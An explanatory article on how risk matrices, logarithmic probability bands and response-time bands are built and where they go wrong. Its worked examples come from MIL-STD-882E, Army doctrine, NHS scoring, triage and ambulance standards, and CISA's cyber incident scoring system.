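# Probability-severity matrices and numerical bands for scoring catastrophic and very unlikely risks

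## What are probability-severity matrices and numerical bands?

A probability-severity matrix, or risk matrix, is a table for rating risks. One axis shows likelihood, meaning how probable or frequent an event is over a stated period. The other shows severity, meaning how much harm the event would do if it happened. Each cell has a risk level, usually a word such as Low or High and often a colour between green and red. To rate a risk, someone picks its row and column and reads the level in the cell where they meet.

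A numerical band is a stated range of numbers that people agree to treat as one category. "Between 1% and 10% in the next ten years" is a band of probability, and "one to nine deaths" is a band of loss. Hospitals also use bands of time to set how soon a doctor must see a patient. Many matrices define each row and column label with a band, but a matrix can use only words, and bands can also be used without a matrix.

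Risk matrices are used in fields as different as terrorism analysis, highway construction and climate change, according to *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which criticizes them. They appeal to people because they seem simple to construct, explain and score, as *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) notes before discussing their problems. More recently, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommended them to companies trying to build AI that matches or outperforms people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks, but warned that likelihood estimates for AI catastrophes may be highly speculative.

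### Building a small matrix

Suppose a safety officer has to rate the flood risk at a riverside caravan park. The officer first needs to name the event precisely, such as "the river overtops the embankment and reaches the caravans", because "flooding" could mean either a wet footpath or a submerged site. The wording can change the rating. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for people who manage the safety of defence equipment, warns against "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one safety issue into several accidents, each of which then looks less risky. If the officer rated summer and winter floods separately, or day and night floods, each might fall one row lower in the matrix.

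The next step is to fix the period and the exposed population, because a likelihood means little without both. In this example, the owner plans ten years ahead and 60 people live on the site. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) allowed engineers to state probability per unit of time, or per event, population, item or activity, and it described each likelihood word both for a single item and for a whole fleet. A "remote" hazard was one that a single item could be assumed never to meet, but that remained possible somewhere in the fleet. For example, if a fault strikes one vehicle in 1,000 over its working life, a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles has about a 63% chance of at least one case.

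The officer then divides each axis into bands and gives every cell a level:

| Likelihood over ten years | Minor (injuries, no deaths) | Serious (1 to 9 deaths) | Catastrophic (10 or more deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (more than 10%) | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (1% to 10%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely (less than 1%) | Low | Low | Medium |

River records suggest a 1% chance of overtopping in any one year, or just under 10% over ten years, so the row is Possible. Severity is harder to rate because everyone walks out if the flood comes in daylight with a warning, but people drown if it comes at night without one. The US Department of Defense told its engineers to rate the worst potential consequence. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that when one issue can end in anything from no harm to multiple deaths, it can be difficult to know which combination of likelihood and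 consequence to use. The officer here assumes a bad but believable night and expects about three deaths, so the column is Serious and the level is Medium.

A risk level affects decisions only once someone attaches an action to it. At this park, Low might mean recording the risk and reviewing it next year, Medium might mean installing a river alarm and preparing an evacuation plan within six months, and High might mean keeping the site empty until the owner has reduced the risk. Koessler and Schuett describe much the same procedure, which they take from IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques. An organisation writes a consequence scale and a likelihood scale with a time horizon, combines them, ranks the cells by priority and links decision rules to the ranks. In practice, scales usually have three to five points, though the British guide allows up to eight.

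Someone filled in those nine cells by judgment rather than calculation. They rated both a likely minor flood and an unlikely catastrophic one Medium, but another officer could reasonably have rated the catastrophic flood higher. Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies do something similar and give consequence more weight than likelihood, because the uncertainty about catastrophic risks is so high.

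### Probability, frequency and the stated period

Frequency is the number of events per unit of time, and it can exceed one. For example, a stream may flood a field three times a year. Probability ranges from 0 to 1 and, in a matrix, usually means the chance that the event happens at least once in the period. People often use one in place of the other, which causes little error when both are small but much more when they are larger.

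To convert one to the other, start with the chance of escape. If the chance of a flood in any year is 1%, the chance of a dry year is 0.99, and the chance of ten dry years running is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. What remains, about 9.6%, is the chance of at least one flood. In general, for a yearly probability p and a period of n years:

probability of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cal OES's *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a conversion table from California's emergency services office, gives a 100-year event a 10% chance of occurring in ten years, 26% in thirty and 63% in a hundred. A 100-year flood may therefore not occur within a given century, or it may occur twice in quick succession. USGS's *Floods*, a page from the US Geological Survey, reports that hydrologists dislike the phrase "100-year flood" because a flood last year does not lower the chance of another this year.

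Earthquake scientists use a similar formula. *Earthquake Hazards 101*, another Geological Survey page, gives the expected number of events as the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years, and the chance of no events as e raised to minus that number. A rate of 0.01 over ten years gives an expected 0.1 events and a 9.5% chance of at least one. This version also works for frequencies above one. For example, three expected events give a 95% chance of at least one. Both formulas assume that one event does not alter the chance of the next and that the rate stays constant, which would be false if a new dam were built upstream.

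The choice of period can change the rating. If the caravan park's owner had planned thirty years ahead instead of ten, and the officer had kept the same bands, the flood would have had a 26% chance, moved up to Likely and been rated High, even though the river was no more dangerous.

The 1% figure comes from records. According to USGS, hydrologists need at least ten years of data to estimate a recurrence interval, have more confidence in an estimate based on thirty, and revise the estimate when a huge flood is added to the record. This is probability in the frequentist sense, which Goerlandt and Reniers define as the fraction of times an outcome would occur in an endless series of repeated trials. They define subjective probability as an assessor's degree of belief given what the assessor knows. A person who gives an event a 10% subjective probability is as unsure of it as of drawing the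 one marked ball from an urn of ten. Both kinds of probability can be used in the same row of a matrix, and the cell doesn't show which kind was used.

### Ordinal scales, logarithmic bands and expected loss

Most matrices use ordinal scales for their rows and columns, so the numbers give an order (4 is worse than 3) but not the distance between steps. Koessler and Schuett point out that, as a result, two risks in the lowest priority category do not necessarily add up to one in the category above.

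Many organisations do arithmetic on the ranks anyway. In NZTA's *Risk matrix*, an example from New Zealand's transport agency, the user multiplies a likelihood rank from 1 to 5 by a consequence rank from 1 to 5. An unlikely catastrophe (2 × 5) and an almost certain minor mishap (5 × 2) both score 10. Treating them as equal is right only if a catastrophe is two and a half times as bad as a minor mishap, which presumably nobody intended to assume.

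Such scores are modelled on expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For the caravan park, this is 0.096 × 3, or about 0.29 deaths per decade, averaged over many parks like this one. Expected loss allows rare large harms to be compared with frequent small ones, if we accept that ten deaths in a single accident count exactly ten times as much as one death.

A single cell can also cover a wide range of expected losses. The cell marked Possible and Serious runs from a 1% chance of one death to a 10% chance of nine, or from 0.01 to 0.9 expected deaths, a ninetyfold range. Wide cells are hard to avoid because real risks differ by many powers of ten. Five equal bands of 20 percentage points would put a one-in-ten event and a one-in-a-million event together in the bottom row. Designers therefore tend to use logarithmic bands, in which each band is ten times the one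 below. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that when both axes use such bands, risk varies by a factor of 100 across one cell. For example, a band of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, combined with a band of one to ten deaths, covers expected losses from 0.00001 to 0.001 deaths per year. The Ministry sensibly concludes that a matrix can show large differences in risk but not small ones.

With logarithmic bands, if every step on both axes means "ten times more", adding the two ranks tracks expected loss, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A risk index in the International Maritime Organization's safety guidelines works this way. The user adds a frequency index to a severity index, so a step up on one offsets a step down on the other. Even a well-scaled matrix can mislead, though, and Cox showed that matrices can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

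### Words, numbers and the space between

Some matrices use only words. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns of Risk Assessment Matrices* (Jensen and Hansen, 2020) describes this as typical of occupational safety, where words for severity label the columns and words for likelihood label the rows. Other matrices tie each word to a range of numbers, as the caravan park's matrix does. A fully numerical matrix replaces the words with ranges of frequency and loss, and a cell may contain an expected loss, such as £45,000 per year.

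The UK Ministry of Defence calls its three kinds qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative. Its semi-quantitative examples, such as "a single death" or an event likely about once a year on one site, are less precise than a range. Mixtures are also common. A company may measure financial risks in money and health risks by the number of people hurt, but describe damage to its reputation in words.

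Numerical ratings can be checked against what happens. If a site rates a hundred unrelated hazards at 1% to 10% over ten years and forty of them happen, the ratings were too low, whereas almost any record is consistent with a rating of "remote". But engineers need a basis for the numbers. In 1977 the US Department of Defense held that a quantitative probability was generally not possible early in the design of a system, and it let engineers work from words and from experience with similar equipment. Hormuth (1977), in *A Guide to DOD System Safety Processes and Organizations*, described projects as usually moving from qualitative to quantified analysis as the design became more definite.

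### What people use a matrix for

The first use of a matrix is to roughly rank a long list of risks early in a project, so that engineers can spend their time on the worst ones. Wide cells do limited harm at this stage because a closer study follows. The bigger weakness is that a matrix rates each risk separately, so a hundred risks can each be rated Low even if their combined risk is high.

Organisations can also use a matrix to decide how senior a manager must be to accept a risk, so that senior people see the main dangers without having to review minor ones. The borders between cells then matter a great deal, because they determine who must sign. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that experts who know the matrix may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that put a risk in a lower cell, where it attracts less scrutiny.

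Matrices also help communicate risks to people who will never read the underlying analysis. These readers can take in a coloured grid quickly, but for the same reason, a risk plotted as a single dot can look more certain than it is. The Ministry suggests drawing error bars around the dot.

### Where the matrix came from

The risk matrix came from system safety engineering, which looks for hazards in a design before they cause accidents. The US military issued its first department-wide standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, in 1969, and the 1977 revision added probability categories to the existing severity categories, according to Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*. Also in 1977, Hormuth's guide set a maximum acceptable probability for each severity category, which for a catastrophic failure was one in a million per hour or per operation. Matrices in words followed in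 1984 and numerical ones in 1993, according to *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation by McAllister and Turner, engineers from the US Air Force and the arms maker Raytheon. They say that a committee chose the numbers, and that the one-in-a-million threshold came from munitions work and appealed because it seemed unapproachable. Other standards spread the format to civilian use; Cox credits the 1993 military standard and a 1999 Australian and New Zealand one with encouraging many organisations and consultants to adopt it. Moseman (2024), in *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part 1*, searched the historical literature for the matrix's origins and found no testing and no mathematical foundation.

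Very rare catastrophes are hard to score on a matrix because they fall in its two open-ended bands. The lowest likelihood band runs from one in a million down towards zero, and the highest severity band runs from a few deaths up to the death of everyone. These catastrophes also leave little or no record from which to estimate a frequency, so the choice of likelihood band depends on a model or someone's judgment.

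## How do armed forces and hospitals place a risk in a matrix?

The US military standard that helped spread the risk matrix is still in force. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), covers defence systems from design to disposal.

### Severity in injuries and dollars

The standard has four severity categories, and each sets limits for injury, environmental damage and money:

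| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | One or more lost work days | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
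| Negligible (4) | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A fault needs to meet only one of a category's criteria to be placed in it, so a fault that could destroy an uncrewed aircraft worth $12 million is Catastrophic, and so is one that could kill a pilot. The top category has no upper limit, so it covers both the death of one sailor and the loss of a ship with 300 aboard. Dollar limits, unlike injury limits, go out of date, and the 2012 revision raised them.

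### Probability in words and numbers

For likelihood, the Department of Defense now has six levels, and an appendix adds example numbers to the descriptions for a single item and for a fleet:

| Level | Over the life of one item | Across the fleet | Example band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 10% or more |
| Probable (B) | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 1% to under 10% |
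| Occasional (C) | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | 0.1% to under 1% |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that engineers can assume it may not happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in a million |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

The appendix is only guidance, but the main text also says that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. Probable and Occasional each cover a factor of ten, whereas Remote covers a factor of a thousand, so mishaps with chances of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 900,000 get the same level.

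The words and numbers contradict each other if both refer to the life of one item. A Probable mishap "will occur several times" in that life, but its numerical band puts the chance below 10%. They can agree only if the number refers to a shorter exposure, such as one journey. A vehicle that makes 100 journeys in its life, with a 3% chance of a mishap on each, will have about three mishaps on average.

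The Department of Defense divides the number of mishaps by a measure of exposure, which the assessor chooses. This can be the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service, among other things. Each programme has to document the numerical definitions it uses. Representative data on how often a mishap happens are generally preferable to verbal descriptions of probability, but where no such data exist, the engineers have to use the descriptions.

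### The code and the matrix

The severity number and the probability letter together form a risk assessment code. A hazard that is both Catastrophic and Frequent is 1A, and the matrix then gives the code a risk level:

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
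| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

The code is more informative than the level. 1E and 4A are both Medium, but 1E is a death that will probably never happen and 4A is a trivial injury that happens often.

The Low rating appears only in the Negligible row, so a hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium, however rare it is, unless engineers eliminate it (level F). The Department of Defense does not let them assign level F on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment. This minimum rating is a sensible precaution against optimistic estimates, but it also means that a one-in-two-million catastrophe and a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe are rated the same.

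Engineers use the same matrix to score a risk before and after they reduce it. They should first try to remove the hazard through design, then change the design to make it less likely or less severe, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. They should avoid relying on that last group alone for hazards in the two worst severity categories.

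A programme can use different definitions or a different matrix if it gets formal approval. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which runs test facilities for the US Air Force, has its own version in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). It defines Frequent as one failure in fewer than 10 cycles and Improbable as one in 1 million to 100 million. It also puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. An important safeguard that depends on a person therefore cannot reduce a mishap's likelihood below level C, and the department-wide matrix still rates a potentially fatal hazard at level C as High.

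### Software, where the standard leaves out probability

In its initial assessment of software, the Department of Defense replaces probability with the level of control the software has, because engineers can't count mistakes in new code the way they can count how often a valve sticks. The assessor combines the level of control with severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5.

The Arnold Engineering Development Complex reproduces the scheme with small changes. Its top control category covers software that can act on dangerous hardware before anyone or anything else could intervene. Lower categories cover software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, needs another party to complete the command, or only gives an operator information. Software that could cause a death gets index 1 if it is autonomous and index 3 if it only informs an operator.

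The index sets how thoroughly the team must analyse and test the software. A 1 means that the design, code and tests need the most work, not that the design is unacceptable, as a 1 might mean for hardware. If the team doesn't do that work, the omission counts as a risk that a manager must either fix or formally accept.

### Which version is in force

The 2012 text now has one amendment, Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023, which added the reduction of civilian harm to the standard's aims (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). None of the changes Hales lists affects the severity, probability or matrix tables. The working group had also looked for a non-government standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. It identified 31 candidates, fully evaluated one and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory matrix.

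DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said the Air Force would prepare a revision F if the working group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the active version, and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex still cited Change 1 in rules dated 1 May 2026.

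### Who may accept the risk

The risk level determines who must sign off before anyone is exposed to the hazard. Under the Department of Defense's (2020) instruction on engineering defence systems, only the acquisition executive of the service or agency concerned, or the department's own, can accept High risks. Serious risks must be accepted at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, while the manager of the individual programme can accept Medium and Low ones. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. The Air Force renamed its program executive officers Portfolio Acquisition Executives from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *New Defense Acquisition Memorandums Address Industrial Base Reform, Cost Transparency*.

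Local rules can lower both a risk's level and the rank of the person who must accept it. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex treats the standard's Serious risks as Medium and the standard's Medium risks as Low. An Improbable but fatal hazard, Medium in the standard, is therefore Low at Arnold, where a squadron commander or director can accept it. A group or division head must accept Medium risks there, and the commander of the whole complex must accept High risks. Approval lasts one year for a High risk, two years for a Medium risk and three for a Low risk.

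### Army doctrine for operations

Soldiers planning a river crossing don't have an engineer's failure data, and may have only minutes to decide. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021), a manual also known as ATP 5-19, replaced a 2014 edition and has a separate matrix for operations. Its likelihood words are frequent, likely, occasional, seldom and unlikely, and its severity words are catastrophic, critical, moderate and negligible:

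| | Frequent (A) | Likely (B) | Occasional (C) | Seldom (D) | Unlikely (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (I) | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical (II) | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate (III) | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible (IV) | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The Army's severity scale includes the mission, so a mission that fails completely is catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. The Army's matrix also has seven Low cells, compared with three in the engineering matrix of MIL-STD-882E. An unlikely event that would put three soldiers in hospital is therefore Low for the Army, but Medium under MIL-STD-882E if it is classed as Improbable.

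The U.S. Army gives examples instead of numerical bands. It rates heat injuries as frequent when soldiers who are not used to the heat go on a battalion run in extreme temperatures, fratricide as occasional, and an explosion of containerised ammunition in transport as unlikely. Its only numbers are that a frequent event will happen given about 500 exposures without proper controls, and a likely one given about 1,000. That gap is narrow, because most people would struggle to tell a 1 in 500 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance by judgment.

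When there is time, planners work through the assessment step by step, preferably in a group. They divide the mission into subtasks, rate each hazard, choose controls, rate the hazard again and record the results on a standard form. During an operation, the same steps may become a quick mental or spoken assessment, which the U.S. Army calls real-time risk management. The Army wants leaders to practise this until it is automatic.

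Each commander sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk that subordinates may accept. If the available controls can't reduce a risk to that level, the person responsible for the task must pass the decision to the next level of command. Whoever decides should have the authority to accept the risk and the resources to reduce it. Unlike a hospital or a factory, the commander may still accept a high risk if the expected benefits outweigh the losses.

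To address a weakness of rating risks one at a time, the U.S. Army also rates the overall risk of a mission. This rating can be higher than that of the worst remaining hazard, but not lower. A commander may rate a mission Medium even though every hazard in it is Low. The manual gives no formula for this, and puts experience and technical competence above any set of codes.

Practice may differ from doctrine. Major Courtney Zimmerman argues that the process isn't working well in operational planning, and that leaders seldom specifically address risk to the force or the mission. Zimmerman suggests the cause may be a single point of failure within an organisation or a lack of education.

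### The NHS matrix

Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) commonly use a five-by-five matrix based on *A risk matrix for risk managers*, which the National Patient Safety Agency published in 2008. The assessor scores consequence from 1 to 5, where 1 is an injury needing little or no treatment, 4 is long-term disability and 5 includes death. Each score also has descriptions for other kinds of harm, such as financial loss and bad publicity. The assessor then scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores to get a result from 1 to 25, although multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order.

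The result falls into one of four risk levels:

| Score | Risk level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Low |
| 4 to 6 | Moderate |
| 8 to 12 | High |
| 15 to 25 | Extreme |

The likelihood words are rare, unlikely, possible, likely and almost certain. In the version with time frames, an almost certain event happens at least daily, a likely one at least weekly, a possible one at least monthly and an unlikely one at least annually. A rare event is one the hospital does not expect for years.

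These steps suit falls, medication errors and lost records, which happen often enough in a busy hospital to count. They are much less useful for disasters. Four of the five steps cover events that happen at least once a year, and the last covers everything rarer, from a death every three years to a fire that kills fifty people once in five centuries. Both score 5 × 1 = 5, which is Moderate.

The agency also allowed hospitals to use probability in place of frequency, mainly for risks with a limited duration, such as those of a building project. In some NHS organisations, the lowest probability band ends at 0.1% and the next at 1%, while in others the lowest band runs up to 1%. A 0.5% chance of a death therefore scores 5 × 2 = 10 (High) in one hospital and 5 × 1 = 5 (Moderate) in another.

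### One fault in both systems

Suppose a military medical service and an NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals) each have 100 ventilators of the same model. Each ventilator runs around the clock for 250 days a year and lasts ten years. The model has a fault that kills one patient about every two years in each fleet, and both organisations have to rate it.

Severity is easy under the military standard, because one death is enough for category 1. The probability level depends on what the assessor puts under the fraction:

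| Exposure | Expected deaths per exposure | Code | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, one year | 0.5 | 1A | High | Acquisition executive |
| One machine, ten-year life | 0.05 | 1B | High | Acquisition executive |
| One machine, one year | 0.005 | 1C | High | Acquisition executive |
| One machine, one day | 0.00002 | 1D | Serious | Program executive officer |
| One machine, one hour | 0.0000008 | 1E | Medium | Program manager |

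The last figure is half a death per year divided by 600,000 machine-hours. All five rows describe the same ventilators and deaths, and the Department of Defense allows assessors to use any of these measures of exposure. An assessor who chooses hours can rate a fault that kills five people in ten years as Improbable, and the program manager can then accept it without a more senior signature.

The verbal definitions don't determine the risk level either. Five deaths across the fleet in ten years fit "several times", which is Occasional and makes the risk High. For a single machine, a 5% chance over its whole life is better described as unlikely but possible, which is Remote and makes the risk Serious.

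Fixing the exposure period would remove most of this freedom. For harm to people, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex uses the duration of the activity or, failing that, either a 30-year system life or the system's remaining useful life. Over 30 years, this fleet would kill about 15 people, so no one could reasonably rate the risk Improbable.

At the NHS trust, the death scores 5 for consequence, but a frequency of once in two years falls between two likelihood rows. It happens less than once a year, which suggests a likelihood score of 1, but that row's description, "not expected to occur for years", fits poorly with something that may well happen next year. An assessor who chooses 1 gets 5 × 1 = 5, a Moderate risk, while one who rounds up to 2 gets 5 × 2 = 10, a High risk.

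Using probability widens the gap. At an average of one death every two years, the chance of at least one in the next year is about 39%. This is below the top band, which starts at 50%, so the likelihood score is 4 and the risk score is 20, or Extreme. The trust can therefore justify any of three risk levels with the same record of deaths.

The assessor also has to rate the likelihood of the harm in the chosen column, not of the fault that could lead to it. If the fault appears every month but an alarm usually brings a nurse in time, it would be wrong to combine the monthly fault with the death and score 5 × 3 = 15. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex has the same rule, and defines probability as the chance that the dangerous situation arises and then causes harm.

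The size of the organisation also affects the score. If ten trusts had ten of these ventilators each, each trust could expect about one death every 20 years. Each would correctly score the fault 5 × 1 and rate it Moderate, although patients across the ten trusts would be dying at the same rate as before. A national body rating the whole fleet could better justify a score of 10, or 20 if it used probability.

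## How do time bands work in triage, evacuation and incident response?

A time band is a category defined by how soon someone must respond. When a patient arrives with chest pain, or an intruder is already inside a network, nobody has to estimate how likely the event is, because it has already happened. Someone must instead judge how much worse it will get and how fast, and the time band turns that judgment into a deadline. Time bands also remove the choice of exposure that gave one ventilator fault five different codes, although someone still has to decide when the clock starts.

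### Medical evacuation

A US soldier who calls for an ambulance or helicopter has to give each casualty a precedence, which tells the dispatcher whom to collect first. The Army and the Air Force use the same words with different limits:

| Precedence | Helicopter or ground ambulance | Air Force evacuation by fixed-wing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Within 1 hour | Immediately |
| Priority | Within 4 hours | Within 24 hours |
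| Routine | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours |

The Army also has an "urgent-surgical" category for casualties who need surgery near the front before they can travel further, and a "convenience" category for moves that are not medically necessary.

Each limit depends on what would happen to the patient during the wait. A Priority casualty is likely to become Urgent if nobody collects them within four hours, while a Routine one should not get much worse in a day. The medic therefore has to forecast, but only for a single patient over a few hours, and can draw on experience of similar injuries.

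The limit for urgent cases used to be two hours. The Journal of Special Operations Medicine's *ATP-P Handbook 11th Edition*, written for special operations medics, has the older limits of 2, 4 and 24 hours. A pickup after 90 minutes would be on time under the handbook's limit but late under the newer one. Anyone who compares evacuation records from different years needs to know which limit applied.

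Medics have an incentive to classify every casualty as Urgent because someone else bears the consequences of a needless flight. The Army's instructions are to avoid overclassification because unnecessary flights are expensive and dangerous. They also tie up aircraft, and if ten casualties are all Urgent, the dispatcher can't tell from the category whom to collect first.

### Five-level triage in hospitals

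Emergency departments face the same problem indoors. Two widely used triage scales, the Manchester and the Australasian, each have five categories with a maximum wait:

| Category | Manchester colour | Manchester limit | Australasian limit | Share of Australasian patients to be seen in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 0 minutes | Immediate | 100% |
| 2 | Orange | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 80% |
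| 3 | Yellow | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 4 | Green | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 70% |
| 5 | Blue | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | 70% |

The Manchester figures come from *Triage categories*, a guide by the training company ProTrainings, and the Australasian figures come from the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023). Both scales call category 3 "urgent", but the Manchester time limit for it is twice as long.

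Under the Australasian policy, a trained clinician rates every patient on arrival, generally in two to five minutes. Staff have to reassess people who are still waiting and change the category if their condition changes. According to *Anexo 1 Outros estilos de triagem internacionais*, a Portuguese table of triage systems, staff using Canada's five-level scale should reassess a level 2 patient every 15 minutes and a level 3 patient every 30.

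The clinical description of each triage category combines likelihood and severity, the two axes of a matrix, into one judgment. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Australasian Triage Scale* (2024) describes a category 3 patient as one whose condition may come to threaten life or limb, or cause significant illness, if assessment and treatment do not start within 30 minutes. "May" expresses likelihood and "life or limb" expresses severity, but the nurse never scores them separately.

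According to RNZCGP, New Zealand's college of general practitioners, the limits for categories 1 to 4 assume that a longer delay may affect the patient's outcome, whereas the 120-minute limit for category 5 is a standard of service.

The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Triage Literature Review* (2011) found no studies that directly validated the maximum waits and the percentage thresholds. There was indirect support, since the categories correspond to conditions in which time matters, but studies had generally found no significant difference in outcomes between categories 3 and 4. The boundary between 30 and 60 minutes may therefore reflect administrative convenience more than medical evidence, at least based on the research available in 2011.

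### Ambulances in England

English ambulance services sort calls into four main categories. Category 1 is for life-threatening illness and injury. Category 2 covers other emergencies, and the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* gives heart attacks, strokes, sepsis and major burns as examples. Categories 3 and 4 are for less urgent calls. The standards, and the performance for January 2026, appear in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ambulance Services*:

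| Category and measure | Standard | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, average | 7 minutes | 8 min 8 s |
| 1, 90th centile | 15 minutes | 14 min 27 s |
| 2, average | 18 minutes | 35 min 4 s |
| 2, 90th centile | 40 minutes | 1 h 13 min 53 s |
| 3, 90th centile | 2 hours | 5 h 2 min 9 s |
| 4, 90th centile | 3 hours | 6 h 37 min 43 s |

For years, ambulance responses to Category 1 calls have missed the 7-minute standard for the average but met the standard for the 90th centile, the time within which crews reached nine out of ten calls. According to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026), the average in July 2026 was exactly 8 minutes and the 90th centile was 14 minutes 23 seconds, and the service last met the average standard in April 2021.

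Triage categories help dispatchers only if they separate the calls. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, counted 737,526 ambulance incidents in February 2026, of which 70,937 were Category 1 and 372,001 were Category 2. Category 2 therefore held about half of all incidents, including both strokes and much less dangerous problems. A dispatcher with one free ambulance and six Category 2 calls has to use finer judgment to choose between them. A wide cell in a risk matrix creates the same difficulty for anyone ranking the risks within it.

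### The US scoring system for cyber incidents

People who respond to a cyberattack often start with little evidence, such as one odd login, and don't know how far the intruder has gone. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore have civilian federal agencies report an incident before it is rated. An agency has one hour to report after its security team identifies a possible compromise. It can send its best estimates and correct them later, and it leaves the analysis of causes until the end. CISA replies within an hour of receiving the report with a tracking number and a risk rating.

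The rating comes from the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), which has eight factors:

- functional impact, or how badly the incident disrupts the agency's services
- information impact, or what data or systems the attackers stole or destroyed
- recoverability, from a predictable recovery with existing resources to no possible recovery
- location of the activity, on seven levels from the outer edge of the business network to safety systems such as fire suppression
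- observed activity, or what the attackers have been doing
- actor characterization, or what type of attacker is responsible
- cross-sector dependency, or how far other sectors rely on the victim
- potential impact, or the national effect if the victim lost all service.

CISA works out the last three itself, because an agency under attack can't be expected to know them.

Each factor has a weight, and each possible answer has a score. The analyst multiplies the answer's score by the factor's weight and adds up the results, which gives a weighted average between 0 and 100, as OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation, explains in its review of incident classification. The total determines one of seven priority levels:

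| Level | Colour | Expected effect on public safety, national security, the economy and similar interests |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Black | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure, stable government or lives |
| Severe | Red | Likely to be significant |
| High | Orange | Likely to be demonstrable |
| Medium | Yellow | Possible |
| Low | Green | Unlikely |
| Baseline, minor | Blue | Highly unlikely |
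| Baseline, negligible | White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |

From blue to orange, the descriptions differ mainly in how likely the harm is. However, they label scores from a weighted checklist of eight factors. None of the factors is a probability, and the calculation does not produce one, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of harm.

CISA's guidelines do not include the weights or the score thresholds between levels. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public tool that uses the same method, has example settings, but US-CERT describes them as notional and different from the internal ones. US-CERT recommends that other organisations set their own. Outsiders can therefore follow the method but can't reproduce an official score.

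### Working one incident through the system

Suppose intruders steal administrator credentials from a federal agency. Its security team finds them on the servers that manage user accounts, and can't predict how long recovery will take without outside help. The factors and answers below follow the official scheme, but the weights and scores are invented for illustration:

| Factor | Finding | Weight | Answer score | Points |
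|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Significant impact on a critical service | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| Information impact | Core credentials stolen | 20% | 85 | 17 |
| Recoverability | Extended | 10% | 70 | 7 |
| Location | Level 3, business network management | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Observed activity | Intruders established in the network | 10% | 70 | 7 |
| Actor | Probably criminal | 5% | 40 | 2 |
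| Cross-sector dependency | Limited | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Potential impact | Moderate | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| Total | | 100% | | 63.5 |

If High began at 65, this incident would be Medium. Two days later, the team finds traces of the same intruders at level 4, the buffer zone between the business network and a critical system. If this raises the location score from 50 to 65, location contributes 9.75 points and the total rises to 65.75, which is High.

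When an incident meets the criteria for High, CISA suggests that the affected agency designate it a "major incident". The agency makes the final decision, using criteria from the White House budget office, and must report a major incident to Congress within seven days of identifying it.

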